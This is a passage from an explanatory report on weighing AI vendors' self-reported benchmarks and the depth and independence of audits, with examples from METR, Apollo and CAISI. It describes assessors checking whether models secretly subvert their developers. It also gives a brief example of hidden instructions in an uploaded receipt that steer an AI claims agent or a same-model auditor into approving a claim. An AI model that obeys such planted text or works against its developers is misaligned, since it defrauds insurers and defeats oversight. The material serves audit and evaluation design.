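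A developer may also have tested a different version of its system from the one it sells. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. *OpenAI's o3 Model Underperforms in Independent Math Benchmark, Raising Transparency Concerns* reports that Epoch measured about 10% on the version released the following April, and suggests that the earlier version was a more powerful configuration. Both figures could be right, but customers could buy only the version that Epoch tested. OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and *The Benchmark Trap* reports that it kept this funding secret until it announced o3.

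Reproducing a developer's score cannot show which tests the developer left out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond. V4 looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but on CAISI's own tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. For example, V4 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, but scored 44% against 60% on a non-public test of rewriting programs in another programming language. CAISI also has an interest in the result, because it belongs to a government that competes with China, but it had committed to its set of tests in advance.

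Two months later CAISI examined another Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) confirms two of the developer's scores and notes that Z.ai published no benchmark results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. The model never refused in ten tasks that required writing code to exploit software flaws.

Some evidence suggests that selection is not a general problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares nine benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with ten on which they had not, and finds no statistically significant sign that developers had optimised for the first group or reported it strategically. But a comparison of so few benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect.

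Readers usually cannot compare a developer's score with one from anyone else. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 101,955 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Scores from the developer alone were most common for agents, the systems organisations are most likely to delegate to. Of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had measured the same thing, 52% differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold, although some of these differences will be chance. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a score, the developers had published none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders had published about a sixth of them.

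### Drug trials funded by the manufacturer

The best-studied parallel is medical research that companies sponsor on their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviews 75 papers comparing this research with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 in 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 76 in 100 industry-sponsored studies would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

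The usual quality checks do not explain this difference. Industry studies did as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. One innocent explanation is that companies may run more trials of drugs they expect to work. But Medical Xpress (2017) lists several other ways the reviewers think a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question and analyses the data. An AI buyer using a checklist of good methods could therefore approve a biased study, so the buyer should also ask why the vendor chose that test and comparator.

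The written conclusion deserves less trust than the numbers. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* reports that the odds of recommending the new drug were 5.3 times as high in trials with for-profit funding as in those with non-profit funding. Differences in the drugs' effectiveness or side effects did not seem to explain this. The interval around the 5.3 figure is wide (2.0 to 14.4), but Cochrane also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in industry studies.

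### What makes a developer's report worth more

A developer's report is stronger evidence if an unreliable system would have been unlikely to produce the same result. The simplest way to achieve this is to register the test in advance. The developer files the version, the test cases, the definition of an error and the pass mark with someone else before running the test, and promises to publish the result whatever it is. This limits the vendor in the calculation above to one try, which raises the value of a pass from 61% back to 90%.

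AI developers rarely preregister their evaluations, and Reuel and colleagues found no link to a registration for any of the 635 benchmarks in their study. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) proposes a mild form of preregistration for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers would state in advance what kind of results would suggest a substantially higher risk, but could change their interpretation later, which makes the proposal easier to accept but weaker.

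Medical trial registries became mandatory, yet according to *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, sponsored research may still be biased in its design, choice of subjects and analysis. Registration has a similar limit for AI systems, because a vendor can register an easy test.

If the vendor published the raw data, including the agent's decision on every claim, the insurer could put back the 240 errors that the vendor's definition had excluded. Raw data also reveals honest mistakes. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a question-by-question comparison of official test records with local reruns. In one test, the official records contained only empty answers from one model, each scored zero, but the model did produce answers in the rerun. The average score alone would have made the model look weak and hidden the technical fault.

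Legal penalties for false statements give a developer a reason to be accurate, and mandatory incident reports prevent it from choosing which failures to disclose. Suppose all these measures together raised the insurer's confidence that the vendor's figures were true as stated from 70% to 90%. The chance of a bad agent would fall from 12% to 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. That is below the insurer's 10% limit for letting the agent settle claims with only a sample reviewed, and the vendor would have met that limit without an outside audit.

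### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, publishes some of the most useful self-reported evidence on any AI system. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

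The crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires from every operator of automated cars. Waymo must report any crash in which someone alleges an injury, and NHTSA can investigate if the reports look inconsistent. Waymo also publishes its mileage and the identification number of each crash report, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

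Outsiders can also check how much the result depends on Waymo's assumptions. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes an upward adjustment because an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

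Other choices are open to debate. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match how police count vehicles. Hawkins (2026) notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

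Insurance claims are a partial check on the developer's reports because other people file them. The reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, according to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo calls its claims research with Swiss Re a collaboration, so this evidence is not fully independent.

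Cruise, Waymo's rival in San Francisco, had the same duty to report crashes. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise showed its officials a video that ended when the robotaxi first stopped, and that it learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. A law firm working for Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

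California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Later that year it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and growing competition.

The fines alone were a weak deterrent, because a company that saw a 50% chance of being caught would have expected to lose only $1 million. Losing the permits was much worse, because Cruise could no longer run its service. A regulator that wants accurate reports should therefore make them a condition of operating.

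The omission also came to light because other people knew what had happened. Crashes on public streets usually have victims, witnesses and police reports, so a company that hides one takes a considerable risk. But when an AI agent wrongly refuses an insurance claim, the customer may never realise the refusal was a mistake. Mandatory reporting would probably miss more failures in insurance claims, unless the insurer also had to check a random sample of refusals.

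### A system's own stated confidence

The weakest kind of self-report is a system's statement of how confident it is in its own decision. Suppose a good claims agent reports more than 95% confidence for 90% of its decisions, and a bad one does so for 85%. The good agent is only 1.06 times as likely to make such a report, so seeing one raises the probability that an agent is good from 50% to 51%. No court can fine the agent for overstating its confidence, and a vendor could train it to report higher confidence without improving its decisions.

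Dixon therefore keeps stated confidence separate from validation history, the record of how reliable the system has proved in tests. An AI can be confident without being reliable, and even a reliable AI may not deserve authority over the decision at hand. A single trust score would mix these, so someone reviewing the organisation's decision could not tell whether a rise in the score meant that the system's record had improved or only that the system had become more confident.

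Similar doubts apply when a model grades its own work. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models each grade conversations by all eleven. After adjusting for how good each model was and how generously it graded, the researchers found that every model favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and 12.9 points for the weakest model. *VirtualCrime* (2026) reports no such favouritism in five pairings of a grader with a model from the same company, so the effect may depend on the task. In the first experiment, the choice of grader affected marks more than self-favouritism did, with the most lenient model's marks about 32 points higher than the strictest one's. A vendor that uses an AI grader should therefore say which one it used and whether it tried others.

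Stated confidence can still be useful once someone has compared it with results. If the insurer found that most of the agent's errors were in claims where the agent had stated less than 80% confidence, it could send all claims below that level to an employee and let the agent settle the rest. The insurer would be relying on its own comparison, which it would have to repeat for each new version of the agent.

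## Judging how deep an audit went

The insurer in the running example became 95% sure of its agent's figures after an outside firm audited them. Whether an audit deserves that much confidence depends on what the auditor did. Two firms could do very different work and both truthfully call it an independent audit. One might interview the vendor's staff and check the sums in a spreadsheet. Another might choose which claims to test, run them through the agent that customers use, and compare the logs with bank payments.

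### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors deal with this problem by stating how much assurance they give. In a limited-assurance check, usually called a review, the accountant mainly questions managers and looks for oddities in the figures, such as profits that rise while sales fall, and digs further only if something looks wrong. Reasonable assurance, the standard for the yearly audit of a listed company, takes much more work. The auditor tests the company's internal controls, compares a sample of entries with invoices and contracts, asks banks to confirm balances directly, and may watch staff count the stock.

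The conclusions are also worded differently. After a review, the accountant writes that nothing has come to their attention that causes them to believe the accounts are materially misstated, where "materially" means by enough to affect a reader's decisions. After an audit, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. This opinion is still not a guarantee, because managers who forge documents or collude can deceive a competent auditor.

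For limited assurance, an auditor of the claims agent would ask the vendor how it selected its 10,000 claims, check that the error count adds up, and look for oddities such as a month with no errors. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would choose the claims itself, rerun them on the version in use, have its own staff judge which decisions were wrong, and check some of the payouts against bank records.

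A clean result is worth more if the auditor would probably have found a problem. The insurer began with a 30% chance that the vendor's figures were not true as stated. Say that limited assurance work would expose untrue figures half the time and reasonable assurance work nine times in ten, and that neither raises false alarms (these rates are invented). After a clean result, the chance that the figures are untrue is:

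limited assurance: (0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) = 18%

reasonable assurance: (0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) = 4%

If the figures are untrue, the insurer returns to its original estimate of a 40% chance that the agent is bad. The overall chance of a bad agent is therefore about 7% after limited assurance and 2% after reasonable assurance, compared with 12% after no audit. The insurer's 95% confidence in the audited figures was justified only if the firm had done something close to reasonable assurance work.

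### The four AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for auditing companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Each level indicates how confident an auditor is in a conclusion and what the auditor still takes on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. They can find that the system does worse on their tests than the company claims, but they will probably miss a problem that the company left out of its documents or that arises in a part of the company they didn't examine. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

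AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company. An auditor at this level could compare a written safety policy with records of what staff did to see whether they followed it. The proposal makes AAL-2 a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

AAL-3 leaves fewer assumptions unchecked and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusion, which goes beyond the reasonable assurance a financial auditor gives. Brundage and colleagues judged that neither level was yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they want developers and auditors to run pilots.

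AAL-4 is so hard because the auditor must rule out deception. The auditor of the claims agent tests a copy on the vendor's servers and reads logs from the vendor's database, so it would need proof that this copy is the same as the one that settles customers' claims and that nobody has edited the logs. A financial auditor can ask the bank for its own record of an account, but usually nobody outside an AI company keeps a second copy of its logs.

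The levels were written for frontier developers, but they can also be applied to the insurer's vendor. The conclusions in this table are invented.

| Level | How the auditor's conclusion might read | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The agent got 7 of 1,000 claims wrong. We relied on the vendor's account of how it chose the claims and which version it gave us. | The vendor chose easy claims or supplied a better version |
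| AAL-2 | We chose the claims. The logs, staff interviews and records of software changes are consistent with an error rate of about 0.7%. | The vendor altered the logs or held back a document |
| AAL-3 | We also examined every other system and procedure that can change a decision, and confirmed most of the vendor's records ourselves. | Several people at the vendor coordinated a careful deception |
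| AAL-4 | The vendor could not have misled us about anything that would change our conclusion. | We made an honest mistake, or the agent has changed since |

An audit's AAL describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, which may be unfavourable. An AAL-4 audit could show almost beyond doubt that an agent is dangerous. A vendor that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" without publishing the result has therefore told its customers nothing about whether the agent works.

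Reviewers do sometimes reach unfavourable conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report about the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One of the main problems was a survey of how staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

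### Abstraction error

Even a thorough audit can mislead if it covers only part of what matters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for reaching a wrong conclusion by judging the whole from only a part or a simplified version of it.

Suppose the insurer splits its claims work among seven agents, as Allianz does in Project Nemo. An auditor tests each agent separately and finds that it gets 0.5% of its cases wrong, within the insurer's limit of 1%. But if a mistake by any agent spoils the claim, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all seven get a claim right is 0.995⁷, or 96.6%, so the whole system gets 3.4% of claims wrong. The auditor could test each agent on a million cases and still miss this, because the tests compare the limit with each agent's error rate instead of the whole system's.

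Auditors can make the same error with a company if they test only its model. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and the way a company is run, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Testing the model alone would not show, for example, whether staff can switch off its safeguards.

Auditors are still learning how to examine groups of agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the breach. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later acknowledged a lack of good ways to understand what AI is doing when many agents work together.

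The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Delegating may have been the only way to cover it all in the time available, but anyone who relies on the findings also relies on the agents' analysis.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

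METR had much more time for its next major investigation. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. The answer matters for safety because a company that develops models faster has less time to check each one before using it to help build the next.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article, quotes METR's summary of its access. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and figures on computing power and staff numbers. It also saw internal surveys and documents, and interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for it. In a few cases Anthropic withheld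 relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with significant uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

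The clearest published evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Scores on an index that Anthropic maintains had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own range was wider, as it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A wider range is sensible because the confidence interval doesn't account for whether the index measures the right thing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures instead of only checking the company's, but the main published measure here was Anthropic's.

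#### What Anthropic redacted

The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

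Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) The public report leaves out most of the reasoning behind that figure, so an outsider can learn METR's view but can do little to check it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said METR was completely independent in forming its conclusions.

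That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but outsiders other than METR could still see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. If a second qualified body read METR's full report of about 100 pages and agreed with it, the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

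Readers of the public version have to trust METR to have interpreted the hidden evidence well, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. They also have to trust Anthropic to have given METR accurate and reasonably complete data. METR's access reduces the risk of false data, because false figures would have had to fit with many other records and with what employees said in interviews, but METR could not check information it never received.

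#### The August risk report

METR also reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In the report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

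METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR had seen both the private and public versions of the risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

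METR's review is a good example of what an audit can add. Someone with only the public report could have checked whether its argument was consistent, but not whether it left out signs of faster progress. Readers should also look for a separate finding on each claim, since it would have been accurate to report either that METR "agreed with Anthropic about the risk" or that it "doubted Anthropic's report".

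On Brundage and colleagues' scale, METR's work at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1, because METR tested the company's account against extensive internal records and interviews. It falls short of a full AAL-2 audit because it covered one question instead of risks across the company. By late 2026, then, frontier companies had reached AAL-1 and parts of AAL-2. AAL-4 was still out of reach, because a company that decides which information is too sensitive to share could use that power to deceive.

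### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements for four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The terms in the table come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
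|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, records of interventions and flagged behaviour; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Alignment (whether models do what they are supposed to) and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | "Agreed access", for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed in October |
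| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without a detailed definition |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Goodfire will also publish its findings, though ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

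The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds the gap in the records. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so such statements are worth looking for in the reports.

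Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because Apollo can learn very little from a record with no attempts in it if OpenAI's monitoring cannot recognise subversion.

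Critics focused on access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

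The critics are right that this is less than employee-like access. An employee who becomes suspicious can ask a colleague in another team, whereas Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on the approved list. That could discourage people who have something awkward to report. But the assessors will see training data, unreleased models and monitoring records that the public cannot see, and Apollo's four months are much better than the six days for the Hugging Face investigation. The value of the arrangement will depend on which of the assessors' requests OpenAI refuses.

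### Can a shallow audit do more harm than good?

Some people object that a shallow audit gives customers false confidence. A company can put an auditor's name on its website, and few of them will read far enough to learn that the auditor saw only what the company chose to show.

An audit can provide real evidence and still lead to a worse decision than no audit if a manager overestimates how deep it went. Suppose the insurer will let the agent settle a class of larger claims only if the chance of a bad agent is below 5%. On the insurer's figures, that chance is 12% without an audit, so the agent stays under approval. A clean report with limited assurance lowers it to 7%, which is still too high. But a manager who mistakes the report for reasonable assurance will put the chance at 2% and let the agent settle those claims without approval.

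For food claims, where the insurer's limit is 10%, the same audit lowers the chance of a bad agent from 12% to 7%, so the insurer can justifiably give the agent more authority. Brundage and colleagues also see value in limited audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline even though it relies heavily on trust, and they call assessments based on public information valuable but insufficient. They think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work, so a limited outside check adds something that self-assessment lacks. Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in the answer because they work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, but the arithmetic supports their view as long as readers know how limited the audit was.

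An auditor should state the level of assurance next to the conclusion, and the company should have to repeat it whenever it cites the audit. A company may also use a shallow audit as a reason to refuse a deeper one. A customer or regulator can prevent this by deciding how deep the audit must be before it begins.

### Questions to ask about an audit report

Someone deciding how much authority to give an AI system can learn a lot about an audit from the answers to these questions:

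- Which claim did the auditor test, and on which version of the system?
- Does the auditor give a positive opinion, or only say that it found nothing wrong? In the second case, how likely was it to notice a serious problem?
- Who chose the test cases, the documents and the people to interview? If the company did, the auditor may have seen an unusually good selection.
- Did the auditor produce its own results, or recalculate the company's? Recalculation catches mistakes in arithmetic but not missing failures.
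- What did the auditor ask for and not receive? A report that lists refusals is more useful than one that just thanks the company for its cooperation.
- How many people worked on the audit, for how long, and how much did they leave to AI? If AI read most of the records, somebody should have checked a sample of its work.
- What did the company remove before publication, and do the conclusions depend on it? If they do, has any other outside body read the full version?
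- Could the company have deceived the auditor without being caught? Below AAL-4 the answer is yes, so the auditor should explain what a successful deception would have required. Having to forge one spreadsheet is very different from having to falsify years of records and coach fifteen employees.

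## Judging how independent an audit was

An auditor can examine an AI system thoroughly and still leave bad findings out of its report because the company it examined pays its fee. Even an honest auditor may overlook the same mistakes as the system if both rely on the same AI model, or may draw conclusions from false records if somebody has edited the logs.

Professional codes for accountants treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that this is not enough for AI agents, which now both conduct and undergo audits. They grade every audit from 0 to 3 on three axes, which they call "principal", "substrate" and "evidence". The table calls these control, technology and records.

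| Grade | Control: who appoints and pays the auditor? | Technology: what does an AI auditor share with the system? | Records: who could have altered them unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody separate, because the agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | The same organisation, through a second team with the same bosses | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | The company that runs the agent or the provider that keeps its logs |
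| 2 | The audited company, which hires a separate organisation | At most a cloud service | Only someone who falsified an entry before it was locked in |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that also guarantees access | No AI component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Only someone who broke into the secure hardware that produced them |

When a person repeats a check by hand, the check shares no AI components with the system, so it gets a 3 for technology. If a vendor refuses to disclose which model its agent uses, the technology grade is at most 1.

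The higher grades for records depend on cryptography. For grade 2, software condenses the agent's log into a short code, which the vendor gives to an outside party. If someone later changes even one payout in the log, it no longer matches the code. The vendor could still write a false entry before handing over the code. Grade 3 closes this gap by requiring the agent to run in a protected part of a processor, which certifies that a particular program produced each record.

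Authentic records can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitors 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. A code for half a page proves only that nobody altered that half. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show what it covers, whether the recording finished and what it left out. A claims agent's log, for example, might be authentic yet omit every claim on which the agent crashed.

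### The lowest grade counts

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because a company seeking an undeserved pass needs only one way to get it. It can pressure the auditor, benefit from a blind spot that the auditor's AI shares with the AI being audited, or falsify the records. The overall grade is 0 if the auditor uses the vendor's model to read the agent's own account of its work, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

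The auditor in the insurance example gets a 2 for control, because the vendor hired it, and a 3 for technology if its staff judged the claims themselves. It gets a 1 for records, because it read logs from the vendor's database, and therefore a 1 overall. Hiring a more prestigious firm would not change these grades, but storing codes for the logs with an outsider would raise the overall grade to 2.

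This rule's weakness is that the three scales are ordinal. They rank audits on each axis but don't measure how far apart the grades are, so a 2 for control may not offer as much protection as a 2 for records. Splitting one grade on the records scale into two would change the overall grade of some audits, even though the audits themselves hadn't changed. The overall grade also depends only on the lowest of the three, so audits graded 1, 1, 1 and 1, 3, 3 both get a 1.

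Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule takes the lowest of an audit's three grades as its overall grade. They compared this rule with alternatives for all 64 possible combinations of grades, using a mathematical model of how many faults each audit would find. Taking the lowest grade overstated the protection against the worst kind of fault in 27% of combinations, while averaging the grades did so in 92%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in 16% but understated it more often than taking the lowest. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read, and they want auditors to publish all three grades beside it. A buyer who sees only the overall grade should ask for all three.

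### Auditors that share blind spots

Suppose a claims agent and an AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the figure is higher:

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The correlation ρ is 0 when the auditor's chance of missing a fault is the same whether or not the agent missed it. If the miss rates are equal, ρ is 1 when the agent and auditor always miss the same faults. With both miss rates at 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + ρ × 0.09, so at a correlation of 0.44, about 5% of faults are missed by both.

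The agent would let through 100 of 1,000 invalid claims. An independent auditor would miss 10 of those 100, and an auditor whose errors are correlated with the agent's would miss about 50. If the correlation were 1, the auditor would miss all 100.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps surprisingly little. If every pair has correlation ρ, then n auditors are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.44, nine auditors are worth 9 ÷ 4.52, or about two. A hundred would be worth 2.2, and no number would be worth more than 2.3.

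Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the 0.44 from Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. Those judges were marking AI-generated text, so the figure may be different for audits. But it suggests that models from different companies can share many blind spots, so buying a second opinion from another vendor may not be enough.

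Nine verdicts are "worth about two" in the sense that their average contains about as much information as the average of two independent verdicts. The chance that all nine auditors miss a fault depends on why their misses are correlated. If there are some faults that no model can detect, about 4.6% of faults could escape any number of auditors. If faults vary in difficulty instead, all nine would miss only 0.9%, which is about the share that two independent auditors would both miss. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that data on pairs of auditors cannot distinguish these cases. Data on groups of three could, because all three would miss 4.65% of faults in the first case and perhaps 3.2% in the second.

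Hidden instructions that fool one copy of a model are likely to fool every copy. For example, a customer could upload a receipt containing hidden instructions to approve the claim. An auditor built on the same model as the agent would read them too and might obey them. A simple program that compares each payout with the policy limit would not follow them, so it would be more useful here than another AI auditor.

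The same concern applies when human investigators use AI to read their evidence, as METR and its colleagues did after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Readers of such a report should find out which company made the models, because models from the company under investigation may have missed the same things its agents were built to overlook.

### What the three axes imply for an audit

To quantify their scheme, Ghanem and Al-Bander imagined an AI agent that checks a company's invoices and calculated the chance that an audit would find and report a fault the agent had missed. The table shows two kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, and an employee rewriting the agent's log afterwards.

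| Audit | Control, technology, records | Overall grade | Hidden instruction | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, separate technology, certified records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60% |
| Regulator's appointee, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 0% |
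| Regulator's appointee, separate technology, certified records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% | 100% |

These percentages come entirely from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from audits of real agents. They assumed that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause that the auditor shares with the agent, which gives the auditor a 9.9% chance of catching a fault the agent missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, an external firm 90%, and the regulator's appointee everything. The internal team's figure is therefore 5.9% (0.60 × 9.9%) and the external firm's is 8.9% (0.90 × 9.9%).

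Other plausible values would move the 5.9% to between 2.0% and 15.7%. A less generous assumption about separate technology would cut the 85.9% to 50.9%. The model also leaves out false alarms and any faults the human auditors find for themselves, so it would underrate an internal team that tests invoices by hand.

The claim that changing the model helps more than changing the firm is therefore a hypothesis that someone should test. The two zeros are better supported because they don't depend on the chosen percentages. If an employee can rewrite a log without leaving a trace, even a fully independent auditor who has only that log cannot discover the change.

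The lowest-grade rule is flawed because it can give a higher overall grade to an audit that finds fewer hidden instructions. An audit graded 2 on all three axes would find 45.8% of them, while the internal team with separate technology, which has a lower overall grade, found 51.6%.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

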